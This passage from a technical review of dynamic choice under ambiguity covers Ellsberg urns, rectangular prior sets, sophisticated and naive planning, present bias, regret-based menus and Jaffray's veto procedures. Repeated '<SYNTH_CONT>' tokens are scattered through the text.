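- **Bet on red.** The worst case is an urn with no yellow balls and twice as many black balls as red, which gives a chance of 1/3.
- **Bet on black.** The worst case is an urn with only red balls, which gives no chance.

The root now chooses red too, and the reversal disappears. But the original plan had exactly a 2/3 chance of winning, since 60 of the 90 balls were black or yellow, and the root now treats that chance as possibly zero. The root has lost the preference for known odds that the set was supposed to represent. Epstein and Schneider acknowledged this drawback and concluded that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency "problematic" in some settings.

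Enlarging the set of probabilities can reverse the root's preference even when the uncertainty is less extreme. Epstein and Schneider used a narrower set, in which black has a probability between 1/6 and 1/2. The root prefers black, by 2/3 to 1/2, but the later subagent prefers red, by 2/5 to 1/3. Enlarging this set makes the root prefer red too, by 1/2 to 4/9.

Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what people learn first. If the announcement is whether the ball is red, the original set is already rectangular, because the chance of red is fixed at 1/3 and the split between black and yellow can be anything. A planner who can choose the order in which information arrives may therefore be able to avoid the conflict without changing anyone's beliefs.

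In many applications the set is rectangular from the start. Epstein and Schneider describe a quantity that rises or falls by one unit each period, where the chance of a rise is somewhere in a fixed interval and may differ from one period to the next. The set therefore already contains every combination of one-period chances. The set for a coin with a fixed but unknown bias is not rectangular, because the bias must be the same on every toss, which excludes most combinations.

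For sets like the coin's, Epstein and Schneider distinguish the probability laws that a decision-maker thinks possible from the set it uses to score plans. The second set may be larger because it also reflects the decision to reason backwards. In their main example of such a set, they found no intuitive choice that the larger set contradicted, but they could not prove that none exists. The urn shows that using the larger set isn't always harmless, even if it doesn't represent what the decision-maker believes. Someone who scores the black plan as if every ball might be red chooses differently from someone who knows that there are 30 red balls.

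### Using one rule at every stage

Sarin and Wakker had already noticed that multiplied-out sets give consistent choices. In *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility* (1998), they asked which criteria a planner could use at every stage of a tree. In their example, a firm decides whether to make a product, learns whether its costs are high or low, and then decides how to market the product without knowing the size of the market. The planner can work backwards, replacing each uncertain prospect with the sure amount it considers equally good, or can score complete plans directly. Sequential consistency requires both methods to give the same values and to use criteria from the same family.

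Later subagents will not object to a plan chosen by a worst-case rule if the planner uses a rectangular set of probabilities. To build one, the planner needs one set of probabilities for costs, another for market size when costs are high, and a third for market size when costs are low. It combines one member from each set in every possible way and scores complete plans with all the resulting joint distributions.

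Other families of decision criteria avoid objections from later subagents only in a restricted form. Under rank-dependent utility, the weight of an outcome depends on how it ranks among the other outcomes. Under betweenness, a mixture of two lotteries is never better or worse than both of them. Sarin and Wakker found that criteria of either kind can depart from expected utility in at most one stage of the tree. For example, a firm could use rank-dependent utility for its uncertainty about costs, but would then need expected utility for its uncertainty about the market. The worst-case rule is therefore unusual in allowing ambiguity at every stage.

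Rectangularity is also a standard assumption in robust dynamic programming, which looks for policies that do well under the worst transition probabilities between states. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reviews results in which this assumption lets a planner calculate a policy's value by combining the worst cases at each state.

### When the enlargement is justified

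Statisticians face the same choice between scoring a rule before the data arrive and scoring each action afterwards. In *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, Lim (2026) shows that scoring afterwards is equivalent to starting with a larger, rectangular set of beliefs, which can include beliefs the planner had ruled out.

In Lim's example, a policy had an effect of either −2 or 2, with equal probability, in the population where researchers studied it. Its effect in the target population is within 1 of that figure, so it is between −3 and −1 or between 1 and 3. The planner believes that the average effect in the target population is zero, so approving the policy has an expected value of zero under every distribution in the set, the same as rejecting it.

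Now the planner receives a signal that identifies the sign of the effect with probability p. After bad news, the worst case is that the effects are large, −3 or 3, since a harmful effect is more likely. After good news, the worst case is that they are small, −1 or 1. If the signal is always right, the worst cases are −3 and 1, which average −1, a value the planner had ruled out from the start. In general, if the planner approves the policy whatever the signal, the average worst-case value is 1 − 2p, so a more accurate signal makes the policy look worse.

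Lim proves that the problem disappears when the ambiguity meets two conditions. First, the planner has definite probabilities for everything that data could reveal, and is uncertain only about what no data could distinguish. Second, no belief links the uncertainty in one case to the uncertainty in another. In the example, the belief that effects average zero is such a link, and without it the enlargement adds no new beliefs about the policy's effect. Lim recommends worst-case scoring after the data only when both conditions hold. The urn fails the first condition because its distributions give different probabilities for "yellow".

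In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, Lim and Park (2026) examine rules that need no probabilities over the possible states of the world. One such rule minimises the largest possible regret, which is the shortfall from the best available result. They argue that many reasonable researchers would abandon these rules after seeing the data. For instance, a regulator might publish a rule for approving drugs and then reject a drug that satisfies it. They show that sticking to such a rule amounts to updating a "least favorable" prior, the probability distribution against which the rule is hardest to improve. But this prior depends on the problem and the available rules, and the researcher may not believe it.

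Their alternative requires probabilities only for the data. After the data arrive, the planner can use any criterion, including a worst-case one. At the start, it averages the scores that its later selves will give. In the urn, suppose the planner gives "not yellow" a probability of 2/3. Betting on red then scores 2/3 × 33.3 + 1/3 × 100 = 55.6, and betting on black scores 33.3. This criterion is less pessimistic than the enlarged set, but it also produces agreement by making red the choice at the root.

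### Experts with vetoes

The distributions in a set can also represent the beliefs of different people. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, imagine a government choosing between two policies on the advice of experts who share its values but disagree about probabilities. If every expert gives one policy a higher expected utility, the government chooses it. If even one expert disagrees, the government chooses the policy with the better worst-case expected utility.

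Their example has the same numbers as the urn. The climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide may be low, medium or high. The experts agree that the probability of low sensitivity is 1/3, but they disagree about the other two probabilities. One policy pays off if sensitivity is low or high, the other if it is medium or high. Because of the disagreement, the government chooses the second policy, which is guaranteed a 2/3 chance of paying off. If it then learns that sensitivity is not high, the same procedure selects the first policy.

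Bastianello and colleagues remove the reversal by adding experts. A new expert takes the probabilities of the possible announcements from one existing expert, and takes its opinion after each announcement from another. They show that adding every such expert follows from two requirements:

- **Prudence.** The enlarged group never reaches a unanimous verdict that the original group did not share, so all the original experts keep their vetoes.
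- **Coherence.** The enlarged group keeps every unanimous judgement of the original group about bets on the announcements, and every one it would reach after an announcement.

The group should be as large as these requirements allow. The result is the smallest rectangular set containing the original one, and the government's choices become dynamically consistent.

The new experts combine real opinions, but nobody need hold the resulting views, and their vetoes can override a preference that all the real experts share. Suppose one ticket pays on red alone and another on black or yellow. Every original expert gives the first a 1/3 chance of winning and the second 2/3, so they all prefer the second. The enlargement adds an expert who considers red certain and so gives the second ticket no chance. The worst-case scores are then 1/9 for the first ticket and 0 for the second, so the government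 chooses the first, which every real expert considers half as likely to win.

Bastianello and colleagues present this as a reasonable response to the extra ambiguity the announcement creates. They also quote an objection from Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci, who consider dynamic consistency compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity doesn't affect. The objection is strong here, because requiring consistency has overturned a judgement on which there was no disagreement. But the result depends on how wide the original set is. With Epstein and Schneider's narrower set, the enlarged group scores the tickets at 1/5 and 4/9 and still chooses the second.

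### Updating with the plan in mind

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the root's preferences and change the later subagent's. Their rules let it update only some of the distributions, and which ones depends on the plan and on the other options that were available. In the 90-ball urn, suppose yellow pays 100 and the plan is to bet on black. The later subagent could keep only the distributions in which black is at least as likely as red. After "not yellow", black's chance is then at least 1/2, while red's could be as low as 1/3, so the subagent bets on black. If yellow pays nothing and the plan is to bet on red, it could keep only the distributions in which red is at least as likely as black, and would then bet on red.

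In this simple case, a later subagent that always gave red and black equal chances would also be willing to follow either plan. Hanany and Klibanoff show that this doesn't work in general, using an urn in which a third of the balls have a known colour and adding an option that pays 19/36 of the prize on either remaining colour. To reject that option and follow the plan, the later subagent must give the known colour a chance of at least 19/36 when yellow pays nothing and at most 17/36 when yellow pays, so no single set of updated beliefs works in both cases.

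Such a later subagent takes account of a payoff it can no longer receive, so the method gives up separability, as McClennen and Machina did for known probabilities. The result is also hard to interpret as a belief about the urn. When yellow pays, the subagent discards urns with few black balls, which at least fits the evidence, since those urns made "not yellow" less likely. When yellow pays nothing, it discards the urns that made "not yellow" most likely. The rules are a way of carrying out a plan, and the evidence alone doesn't justify them.

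Dynamically consistent updating rules can still be used. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) gives algorithms for the worst-case rule. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the approach to other criteria, including the smooth model. That model assigns probabilities to the possible distributions and penalises plans whose expected utility varies between them.

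*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) starts from the problem that ordinary updating ignores evidence about which distribution is right. In its example, a delivery robot has dropped 1,000 cupcakes, and either one or ten are broken. A passer-by reports that the first 100 are fine, which makes ten broken cupcakes less plausible. But if the robot updates each hypothesis separately, there is still one broken cupcake under the first and ten under the second. The same would be true if the passer-by had reported that the first 990 were fine.

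Halpern and Leung therefore weight each distribution by the probability it gave the evidence, divided by the highest probability any distribution gave that evidence. Any unequal starting weights also enter the calculation. For each option, the subagent multiplies the expected regret under each distribution by that distribution's weight. It then chooses the option with the smallest maximum weighted regret.

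This rule removes the reversal in the two-stage urn. At the root, all weights are 1. The largest expected regret is 66.7 for betting on red and 33.3 for black, so the subagent plans to bet on black. After "not yellow", the largest expected regret without weights would be 66.7 for red and 100 for black, so the subagent would switch to red. But the 100 comes from the urn with no black balls, where the announcement had only a 1/3 chance. With weights, black's figure falls to 33.3 while red's stays at 66.7, so the subagent still bets on black.

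The figures are the same if yellow pays nothing, since the payoff on yellow doesn't affect the regret from betting on the wrong colour. The subagent then bets on black at both stages, although only red has known odds. Like rectangularity, this remedy therefore fails to reproduce one of Ellsberg's two choices, though not the same one. It also assumes that one distribution governs all the observations, as it does for a single urn.

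### Choosing without any probabilities

Sometimes the planner knows only which outcomes are possible. Fargier and Guillaume (2018), in *Sequential decision making under uncertainty*, give a condition under which working backwards still finds a plan that is best at the root and at every later decision. The condition, which they call weak monotonicity, is that if a criterion ranks one list of payoffs at least as high as another, it must still do so after the same payoffs are added to both.

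MAX+MIN fails this test in the Enter tree. It ranks Gamble above Settle, but adding the payoff of 20 to both lists reverses the ranking.

MAX+MIN is equivalent to one case of the Hurwicz criterion, which multiplies the highest payoff by a degree of optimism between 0 and 1, multiplies the lowest by 1 minus that degree, and adds the two. Fargier and Guillaume give a counterexample for another case. The best plan in their tree has a lowest payoff of 0.04 and a highest of 1, so it scores 0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.904. (They print the degree of optimism as 0.1, but their formula gives this score only if it is 0.9.) The plan goes up at one of the later decisions. Going down there would reduce the lowest payoff to 0 and leave the highest at 1, for a score of 0.9. But the subagent at that decision cannot reach the payoff of 1. It scores going up at 0.684 and going down at 0.864, so it goes down.

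Fargier and Guillaume propose two rules that do satisfy weak monotonicity. Both use a threshold that separates hazards from opportunities:

- **The cautious rule** scores a plan by its lowest payoff if any payoff is below the threshold, and otherwise by its highest.
- **The adventurous rule** scores a plan by its highest payoff if any payoff reaches the threshold, and otherwise by its lowest.

With a threshold of 3 in the Enter tree, the cautious rule scores Enter-Settle at 20, Stay out at 19 and Enter-Gamble at 0. After E, it scores Settle at 5 and Gamble at 0, so both subagents want to settle.

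These rules need only a ranking of outcomes and a threshold, and a planner can apply them quickly even in large trees. They can also select compromises that the Hurwicz criterion never would. Suppose the worst and best payoffs are 0.55 and 0.55 for the first option, 0.39 and 0.7 for the second, and 0.2 and 0.9 for the third. As optimism increases, the Hurwicz criterion switches directly from the first option to the third. The cautious rule picks the second when the threshold is above 0.2 and no higher than 0.39.

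But the rules ignore much of the information about payoffs. With a threshold of 3, the cautious rule is indifferent between payoffs of 0 and 5 and payoffs of 0 and 20, although the second pair is never worse and sometimes much better. Fargier and Guillaume consider the adventurous rule too reckless because one good possibility can outweigh any number of bad ones. They recommend the cautious rule for planners who want a guaranteed level of performance.

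### Rules that leave plans unranked

All the criteria so far give every plan a score. A planner facing ambiguity may prefer a rule that eliminates bad plans and leaves the rest unranked. One such rule, E-admissibility, keeps every plan that is best under at least one distribution in the set. In *Characterizing Factuality in Normal Form Sequential Decision Making*, Huntley and Troffaes (2009) asked when a rule is factual, meaning that the same options survive at a later decision whether one considers that decision alone or as part of the whole tree.

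In their simplest example, the subagents rule out only dominated plans. The first subagent can take 0 or continue. If it continues, the next subagent chooses between a sure −1 and a bet that yields −2 or 2, depending on an event. Neither of these options dominates the other when considered alone, so the later subagent may choose either. In the whole tree, however, taking 0 at the start dominates continuing and accepting −1, so the only surviving plans are to take 0 or to continue and bet. If the first subagent continues, intending the bet, the later one is still allowed to take the −1, and together they will have carried out a dominated plan.

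Huntley and Troffaes prove that a factual rule must rank all options in a transitive order, possibly with ties. This excludes E-admissibility and most other rules that leave options unranked. Such a ranking isn't enough, however, because the worst-case rule produces one and still fails in the urn example.

Factuality is also not necessary for finding a plan that later subagents will accept. *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (2011) shows that a similar condition is sufficient but not necessary for working backwards. The adventurous rule provides an example. With a threshold of 6 in the Enter tree, both ways of entering score 20 at the root, while the later subagent scores Gamble at 12 and Settle at 5. The rule isn't factual, because Enter-Settle is among the best plans at the root and the later subagent would reject it. But a planner who works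 backwards will choose Enter-Gamble, which no other plan beats at the root and which the later subagent also prefers.

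## Removing plans that a later stage would abandon

When subagents disagree, the planner can still fall back on sophisticated choice, also called consistent planning. Strotz treated expected disobedience as a second limit on a consumer's plans, besides the budget. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, quote his rule, which is to find "the best plan among those that he will actually follow".

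### Working backwards through the tree

The procedure starts at the end of the tree, where no later subagent can interfere:

1. At each of the last decision points, work out which move the subagent there would choose by its own criterion.
2. Delete every plan that needs a different move at any of those points.
3. Go back one stage. Each subagent there compares the continuations that survive, and the planner deletes every plan that needs anything other than its favourite.
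4. Repeat until only the root's decision remains. The root picks the survivor that it scores highest.

In *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, Hu and Zhou (2024) write this as a series of optimisation problems. At each date, the agent looks for its best plan, subject to the constraint that it will later act as the previous steps predict.

Under expected utility, the planner can replace each solved decision with its score and discard the details, but other criteria may not allow this. In the Enter tree, the later subagent finds Gamble as good as a sure 6, because both score 12 (for the sure 6, 6 + 6). If the planner replaced the second decision with 6, entering would appear to pay 6 or 20, for a score of 26. But entering and then gambling actually pays 0, 12 or 20, which scores 20. The planner therefore has to bring the surviving plans back to the root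 with all their payoffs.

If we treat each subagent as a player in a game, the result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. At every decision point, even one that the plan never reaches, the subagent cannot do better by changing its own move, given what the later subagents will do. Jaffray considers the result credible because it never relies on a subagent acting against its own preferences at the time. But it requires each subagent to predict what the later ones will want.

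### Why the root stays out

At the second decision in the Enter tree, the later subagent prefers Gamble, so the planner deletes Enter-Settle. That leaves Enter-Gamble, which scores 20, and Stay out, which scores 23, so the planner stays out. By the planner's own criterion, this is better than naive choice, which ends in Enter-Gamble. But Stay out is the only dominated plan in the tree, since Enter-Settle would have yielded 1 more whatever happened.

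Jaffray found the same kind of loss under Choquet expected utility, a criterion that can give events of unknown probability less weight than events with known odds. In his tree, a coin toss determines whether a subagent may bet on black or on yellow in the 90-ball urn. Either way, the subagent would rather bet on red, which rules out the plan of betting on black after heads and yellow after tails. The root therefore chooses a bet that always pays slightly less than that plan.

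### How to recognise a sophisticated chooser

We can't directly observe what a root subagent expects later subagents to do, so Gul and Pesendorfer infer it from choices between whole decision problems. Suppose the root in the Enter tree can choose between three versions of entering. Entering scores 25 if only Settle is possible after E, and 20 if only Gamble is. When both are possible, a naive root scores entering at 25 because it expects to settle, while a sophisticated root scores it at 20. So if the root prefers the Settle-only version but is indifferent between the other two, it must expect Gamble to follow when both are possible.

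That expectation could be wrong. To test it, Gul and Pesendorfer remove options that the later subagent would not actually choose. If the root's expectations are correct, removing them should not change how it ranks the problems.

Their model has no uncertainty. Siniscalchi extends the approach to uncertain events and to almost any criterion and updating rule. With this approach, an observer can identify sophisticated choice from one person's choices at the start alone, without assuming that the person consists of several selves playing a game.

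### When a later subagent is indifferent

If two moves tie for a later subagent, either could follow, and the root may care a great deal which one does. Siniscalchi gives an example with the two-stage urn and the worst-case rule. This time, the set of distributions gives red a probability between 1/90 and 30/90 and black a probability between 2/90 and 15/90. Yellow again pays 100. After "not yellow", each bet has a worst-case chance of 1/16, so the later subagent is indifferent. The root's scores are:

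- Enter, then bet on red: 83.3
- Enter, then bet on black: 66.7
- Safe option (50 on red or black, 100 on yellow): 75

The root should therefore enter if the later subagent will bet on red, and take the safe option if it will bet on black.

In consistent planning, the subagent immediately before the tie decides how to break it. Here that subagent is the root, so the later subagent bets on red and the root enters. In Siniscalchi's interpretation, the root expects that it can commit to either tied move, but never to a move that the later subagent likes less. This assumption is optimistic, which is odd for an agent that otherwise scores everything by its worst case.

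The rule is easiest to defend when the subagents are selves of one person, since an indifferent self may as well do what it previously intended. An indifferent manager has no such reason to favour the executive's plan. An executive who doubts the manager could take the safe option or break the tie by adding a small bonus to the red bet.

Siniscalchi also considered a simpler rule, under which the root must be indifferent between two moves whenever the later subagent is, but this is far too strong. In the Enter tree, it would require the root to give gambling and a sure 6 the same score, although MAX+MIN scores entry at 20 with the first and 26 with the second. Under nearly all the usual criteria, every continuation has a sure amount that the later subagent finds equally good, so the rule would allow the planner to replace every continuation with a sure amount, as under expected utility. Siniscalchi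 proves that, under mild conditions, this forces the subagents to be dynamically consistent, which would rule out Ellsberg's choices and leave no conflict to resolve.

Ties cause a different problem when there are infinitely many options. Suppose the root can pass on any sum up to 100 and wants to pass on as much as possible. At exactly 100, the last subagent is indifferent between saving the money and spending it, and the subagent just before it breaks the tie in favour of spending, which the root strongly dislikes. The root then prefers 99 to 98 and 99.9 to 99, but no sum is best. Gul and Pesendorfer, building on an example by Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari, show that Strotz's model may not be well defined in such problems. They propose an approximation that is always well defined and can't be distinguished from the original using any finite set of observed choices.

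### Whether deleted plans count as missed opportunities

Regret-based criteria compare each plan with a list of alternatives, called a menu, so the planner must also decide whether deleted plans stay on the menu. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) illustrates the problem with a student who has an exam in two days and doesn't know how hard it will be. The payoffs below, which combine enjoyment and exam results, are invented to fit the paper's example, and the third kind of exam is an addition.

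| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam | Exam that suits rested students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Play both days | 1 | 8 | 7 |

On the first day, the largest possible regret is 10 for studying both days, 6 for playing and then studying, and 9 for playing both days. The student wants to minimise her largest possible regret, so she plays, intending to study the next day. On the second day, she can no longer study both days. If she compares only the two remaining plans, the largest possible regret is 4 for studying and 3 for playing, so she plays again.

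The student would have studied if she had kept the lost plan on the menu. Her largest regret would then have been 6 for studying and 9 for playing on the second day, because the exam may be hard and she could have had 10. Halpern and Leung prove that such a reversal never occurs if the menu always includes every original plan and the agent learns nothing new along the way. But keeping lost plans on the menu gives up separability, since the student's choice then depends on an option she no longer has.

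Keeping lost plans on the menu may not be enough if the agent does learn something. In another version of the example, the exam may be short or long, as well as hard or easy. After the first day, the student learns whether it will be hard or easy. She initially plans to study on the second day, but she then prefers to play in either case.

Now suppose that the second-day student ignores lost plans and the first-day student foresees this. The first-day student deletes "play, then study" and chooses between studying both days and playing both days. If the deleted plan doesn't count as a missed opportunity, the largest regret is 8 for studying and 9 for playing, so she studies both days. If it does count, the largest regret for studying is 10, because the exam may suit rested students, and the largest for playing is still 9, so she plays both days. Her choice therefore depends on whether a plan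 that she cannot carry out counts as a missed opportunity.

Halpern and Leung leave open whether an agent should measure regret against plans it would later abandon. They note that the economist Takashi Hayashi, in his model of sophisticated regret, includes only plans that the agent can carry out. An agent that also counts the others understands that its preferences will change, but still measures itself against plans it cannot make itself follow. Leaving those plans out seems more sensible for a planner that wants advice about what it can get, and it simplifies large problems. The planner then has to recalculate regrets after each round of deletions, because removing a plan can change the regrets of those that remain.

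### How badly a present-biased planner can do

The procedure finds the best of the surviving plans, but that plan may be much worse than the best feasible one. In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016), Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan worked out how much worse it can be for agents who give too much weight to the present. Their agent multiplies any immediate cost by a number b > 1 and counts later costs at face value. They judge the result by its total cost without this multiplier.

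Suppose b is 2 and a report takes 1 unit of effort to write on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday or 2.25 on Saturday. On Friday, writing it immediately would feel like 3 units, so the agent would wait until Saturday. A naive agent doesn't foresee this, so on Thursday it compares a felt effort of 2 with 1.5 on Friday, waits, and ends up writing the report on Saturday with 2.25 units of effort. A sophisticated agent foresees the delay, so it compares 2 with 2.25 and writes the report on Thursday.

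Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated agent's total cost is never more than b times the lowest possible, however long or complicated the task. To see why, suppose the bound already holds from every later point. If the agent takes the first step of the cheapest route, that step feels b times as costly as it is, and the rest will cost at most b times the minimum from there. This option's felt cost is therefore at most b times the lowest total. The option the agent actually chooses has a felt cost no higher than this, and its true cost is no higher than its felt cost.

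The bound is tight. If the agent could delay the report only until Friday, when it would cost 1.99, the agent would still delay and incur almost twice the minimum cost. No comparable bound holds for a naive agent, whose cost can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

Foresight can still increase the total cost in some cases. Suppose b is still 2 and there are two ways to do a job. The first costs 100 now and then either 1 at the next stage or 1.9 at the stage after that. The second costs nothing now and 201.8 later. The naive agent expects to incur the cost of 1 at the next stage, so it perceives the first way as costing 201 and chooses it. It then delays, and its total cost is 101.9. The sophisticated agent foresees the delay, so it perceives the first way as costing 201.9 and chooses the second. Its total cost is 201.8, almost twice as much, to avoid a delay that would have added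 0.9.

When the stages bring rewards instead of costs, sophisticated agents can do far worse. For example, suppose an agent can take a prize only once, and the prize starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1.9 at each of ten stages. With b at 2, each later self would take the prize as soon as it could. The first self foresees that waiting would bring only 1.9, which is less than the felt value of 2 for taking the prize now, so it takes 1. Waiting until the end would have brought about 613. A naive agent waits until the second-to-last opportunity and gets about 323. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a naive agent always collects at least 1/b of the best possible reward, while a sophisticated agent's share can be exponentially small.

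A larger reward can also stop a sophisticated agent from starting a task it would complete for a smaller one. In another of their examples, again with b at 2, the first step costs 3, and the agent can then finish for 3 at the second step or for 5 at the third, receiving a reward at the end. With a reward of 9, the agent knows it will finish at the second step, because the third would feel like 10. The whole task then feels like 6 + 3 = 9, which is just acceptable. With a reward of 10, the agent would be willing to take the third step, so it would put off finishing until then. The whole task now feels like 6 + 5 = 11, so the agent never starts. It would start if the reward were 11.

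These results assume that the agent knows its own bias. If it overestimates b, its cost is at most its estimate of b times the minimum cost. But if it underestimates b even slightly, it can do as badly as a naive agent in the worst case. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that most people underestimate their bias.

### Reaching the same plan by trial

An agent that doesn't reason backwards may reach the same plan by observing itself. Hu and Zhou study problems in which the only decision is when to stop. One of their examples is a gambler who plans to leave the casino if she loses and carry on if she wins, but does the opposite once she is there. In each round of their method, she notes what she did at every point in the previous round. She then chooses her best move at each point, assuming her later selves will behave as they did in that previous round.

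The last decision is right from the beginning because it doesn't depend on any prediction. Each round then corrects at least one earlier stage, so an agent that must stop by period T reaches the sophisticated plan after at most T − 1 rounds. Hu and Zhou use the number of rounds to measure how inconsistent the agent's preferences are.

In one five-period example, the gambler initially plays. After one round of self-observation she decides not to start, and after two rounds her whole plan matches the sophisticated one. In a second example, with less probability distortion, one round is enough. Hu and Zhou conclude that greater distortion means more rounds, but the two examples also differ in how strongly the gambler's sensitivity to gains and losses diminishes, so they don't isolate the effect of distortion.

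Hu and Zhou give an exact formula for a present-biased agent with an unpleasant task. Suppose the agent must act by day 10 and would rather act today than wait three days or more, but would put the task off for one or two days. The sophisticated plan is to act on day 10, 7, 4 or 1, so an agent starting on day 0 waits one day. A naive agent, who would wait until day 10, needs six rounds to reach this plan, because days 7, 4 and 1 each take two rounds to settle. In the first round, the agent sees that it would wait too long and decides to act at once on all the earlier days. In the second, it sees that it would act tomorrow anyway and decides to wait.

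### Signs that the procedure costs too much

The clearest warning is a result that is dominated by a deleted plan. In the Enter tree, anyone can see that Stay out is worse than Enter-Settle without knowing any probabilities or accepting the root's criterion. But the planner can notice this only if it compares the result with the plans it has deleted.

The root would also pay to avoid information, which is another warning. In the original two-stage urn, with yellow paying 100, a subagent that bets before hearing whether the ball is yellow chooses black, which scores 66.7, but one that hears first chooses red, which scores 33.3 at the root. The root would therefore pay up to 33.3 to bet before the announcement. Jaffray counts this as choosing a dominated plan, since the subagent could have heard the announcement for free and bet on black anyway.

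Siniscalchi thinks such behaviour makes sense, because information that arrives before the decision also takes away the root's control over it. In his example, a subagent can win 100 by guessing which of two possibilities is true, after seeing a signal that is wrong one time in five. Without the signal, any guess scores 10. If the root could commit to following the signal, the score would be 80. But whichever signal appears, the set of distributions includes one under which that signal is always wrong, so the worst-case rule makes the later subagent bet against it. The root foresees this and scores the problem at 20, so the signal still helps, but it adds only 10 to the score instead of 70.

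The agent at the root may also be willing to give up some value for commitment. In the Enter tree, it would give up as much as 1 to have Gamble removed, because Stay out is worth exactly 1 less than Enter-Settle in every case. In the growing-prize example, removing only the second-to-last opportunity to take the prize would make every earlier self wait, and the agent would get 613 instead of 1. Kleinberg and colleagues show that removing a small fraction of the options can always reduce an exponential loss to a much smaller one.

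An agent that gives something up to restrict its later choices is less clearly wasteful than one that chooses a dominated plan. Gul and Pesendorfer consider a saver who prefers an asset she cannot sell early. If her later self has different aims, buying the asset helps her earlier self but harms her later one. If early spending is a temptation she cannot resist but would always rather not face, the purchase helps both.

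In the Enter tree, the procedure harms the later subagent too. If E happens after the root has stayed out, the payoff is 4, which scores 8 by the later subagent's criterion, while settling would have scored 10. The economist Paul Grout showed that all the subagents may lose in this way. If the root could trust the later subagent to settle, that subagent would give up the 2 points it could gain by gambling, but it would still score 2 points more than if the root had stayed out. Procedures that rescue deleted plans rely on concessions of this kind.

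## Vetoes with a stated tolerance

In papers from 1998 and 1999, Jaffray proposed several procedures for getting subagents to agree on a plan that sophisticated choice would delete. The subagents share the aim of avoiding dominated plans, and the procedures differ in how much each subagent gives up to achieve it.

A subagent that cares only about what can still happen from its own decision point has no obvious reason to share that aim. Jaffray replied that all the subagents who might exist at a given date should collectively reject a dominated plan because, between them, they face every case in which it does worse. That gives the group a reason to reject the plan, but the subagent that makes the concession may not gain from it.

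### Ruling out moves

The least a subagent can promise is to make only moves that belong to some undominated plan. Jaffray called this justifiable choice, because the agent can afterwards defend whatever it did by naming an undominated plan that would have led to the same moves. The planner cuts all other moves from the tree and then works backwards, as in sophisticated choice. In the Enter tree, this removes Stay out. The later subagent still gambles, so the result is Enter-Gamble, which no other plan dominates.

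The promise protects an agent against money pumps, in which it pays a fee to return to an earlier position. If it refuses to pay, it has the same opportunities and keeps the fee, so no undominated plan includes paying. The same reasoning rules out paying to avoid information.

This kind of protection can leave the root worse off by its own criterion. In the two-stage urn, where yellow pays 100, the root would score 56.7 if it paid 10 to bet on black before the announcement. The promise rules out that payment, so the later subagent bets on red and the root scores only 33.3.

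Justifiable choice can also produce a dominated plan, because moves that each belong to some undominated plan may combine into a dominated one. Jaffray showed this with a tree with eight possible states of the world. A smaller example adds decisions to the Enter tree after the agent stays out. If E happens, the agent can hold for 4, or speculate for 1 in E1 and 6 in E2. If E doesn't happen, the agent can hold for 19, or speculate for 10 in one case, N1, and 25 in the other, N2.

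| Plan | E1 | E2 | N1 | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter-Gamble | 0 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| Enter-Settle | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Stay out, speculate only if E happens | 1 | 6 | 19 | 19 |
| Stay out, speculate only if E doesn't happen | 4 | 4 | 10 | 25 |
| Stay out and hold either way | 4 | 4 | 19 | 19 |

Enter-Settle dominates the plan in the bottom row, but no plan dominates any of the other four. Every move in the tree appears in at least one of those four, so the planner cuts no moves. Under MAX+MIN, the subagents who decide after staying out prefer to hold, by 8 to 7 if E happens and by 38 to 35 if it doesn't. The subagent who decides after entry gambles. At the root, staying out therefore scores 23 and entering scores 20, so the choice is to stay out. Together, these choices carry out the dominated plan, even though everyone has kept the promise.

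### Choosing among whole plans

To guarantee an undominated result, the subagents have to choose among complete undominated plans. The planner can generate these by giving every state a positive weight and finding the plan with the highest weighted total. Any plan that dominated it would have a higher total, so this method never produces a dominated plan. It is also quick, because the total works like an expected payoff, which lets the planner find the best plan by working backwards. In the Enter tree, equal weights produce Enter-Gamble. Giving E1 twice the weight of E2 produces Enter-Settle, and no positive weights produce Stay out.

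Jaffray's procedure for unlimited cooperation works backwards through the generated plans. Each of the last subagents marks its favourite continuation. One stage earlier, a subagent considers only generated continuations that contain at least one marked favourite, and marks the one it likes best. It has to take that continuation as a whole, so if a chance event leads to one of two later decisions, the continuation may include the favourite at one and something much less attractive at the other, which the subagent there must accept.

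"Unlimited" does not mean that everyone obeys the root. In the Enter tree, the later subagent marks Gamble. Enter-Gamble is the only generated plan that contains Gamble, so the procedure ends there. Jaffray thought it unrealistic to expect subagents to accept any alternative, however unattractive, for the sake of an undominated plan, so he limited what each would give up.

### The simple veto process

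Jaffray imagined an analyst advising one person. The analyst finds out what the person would choose in single decisions and what their tolerance is for departing from those choices. The process then runs as follows:

1. List some undominated plans and give each a label.
2. Cut every move that belongs to none of them, and mark each remaining move with the labels of the plans that use it.
3. At each of the last decision points, find the highest score that any listed continuation gets from the subagent there. That subagent vetoes every plan whose continuation falls short of this score by more than its tolerance.
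4. Go back one stage and repeat, using only the plans that nobody has vetoed.
5. At the root, choose the remaining plan with the highest score. If no plan remains, the subagents have failed to agree.

In the Enter tree, the list contains Enter-Gamble and Enter-Settle, and the planner cuts the Stay out option. The later subagent scores Gamble at 12 and Settle at 10. If its tolerance is 2 or more, it vetoes neither plan, and the root chooses Enter-Settle, which it scores at 25, over Enter-Gamble, which it scores at 20. If the tolerance is below 2, the later subagent vetoes Enter-Settle, and only Enter-Gamble remains.

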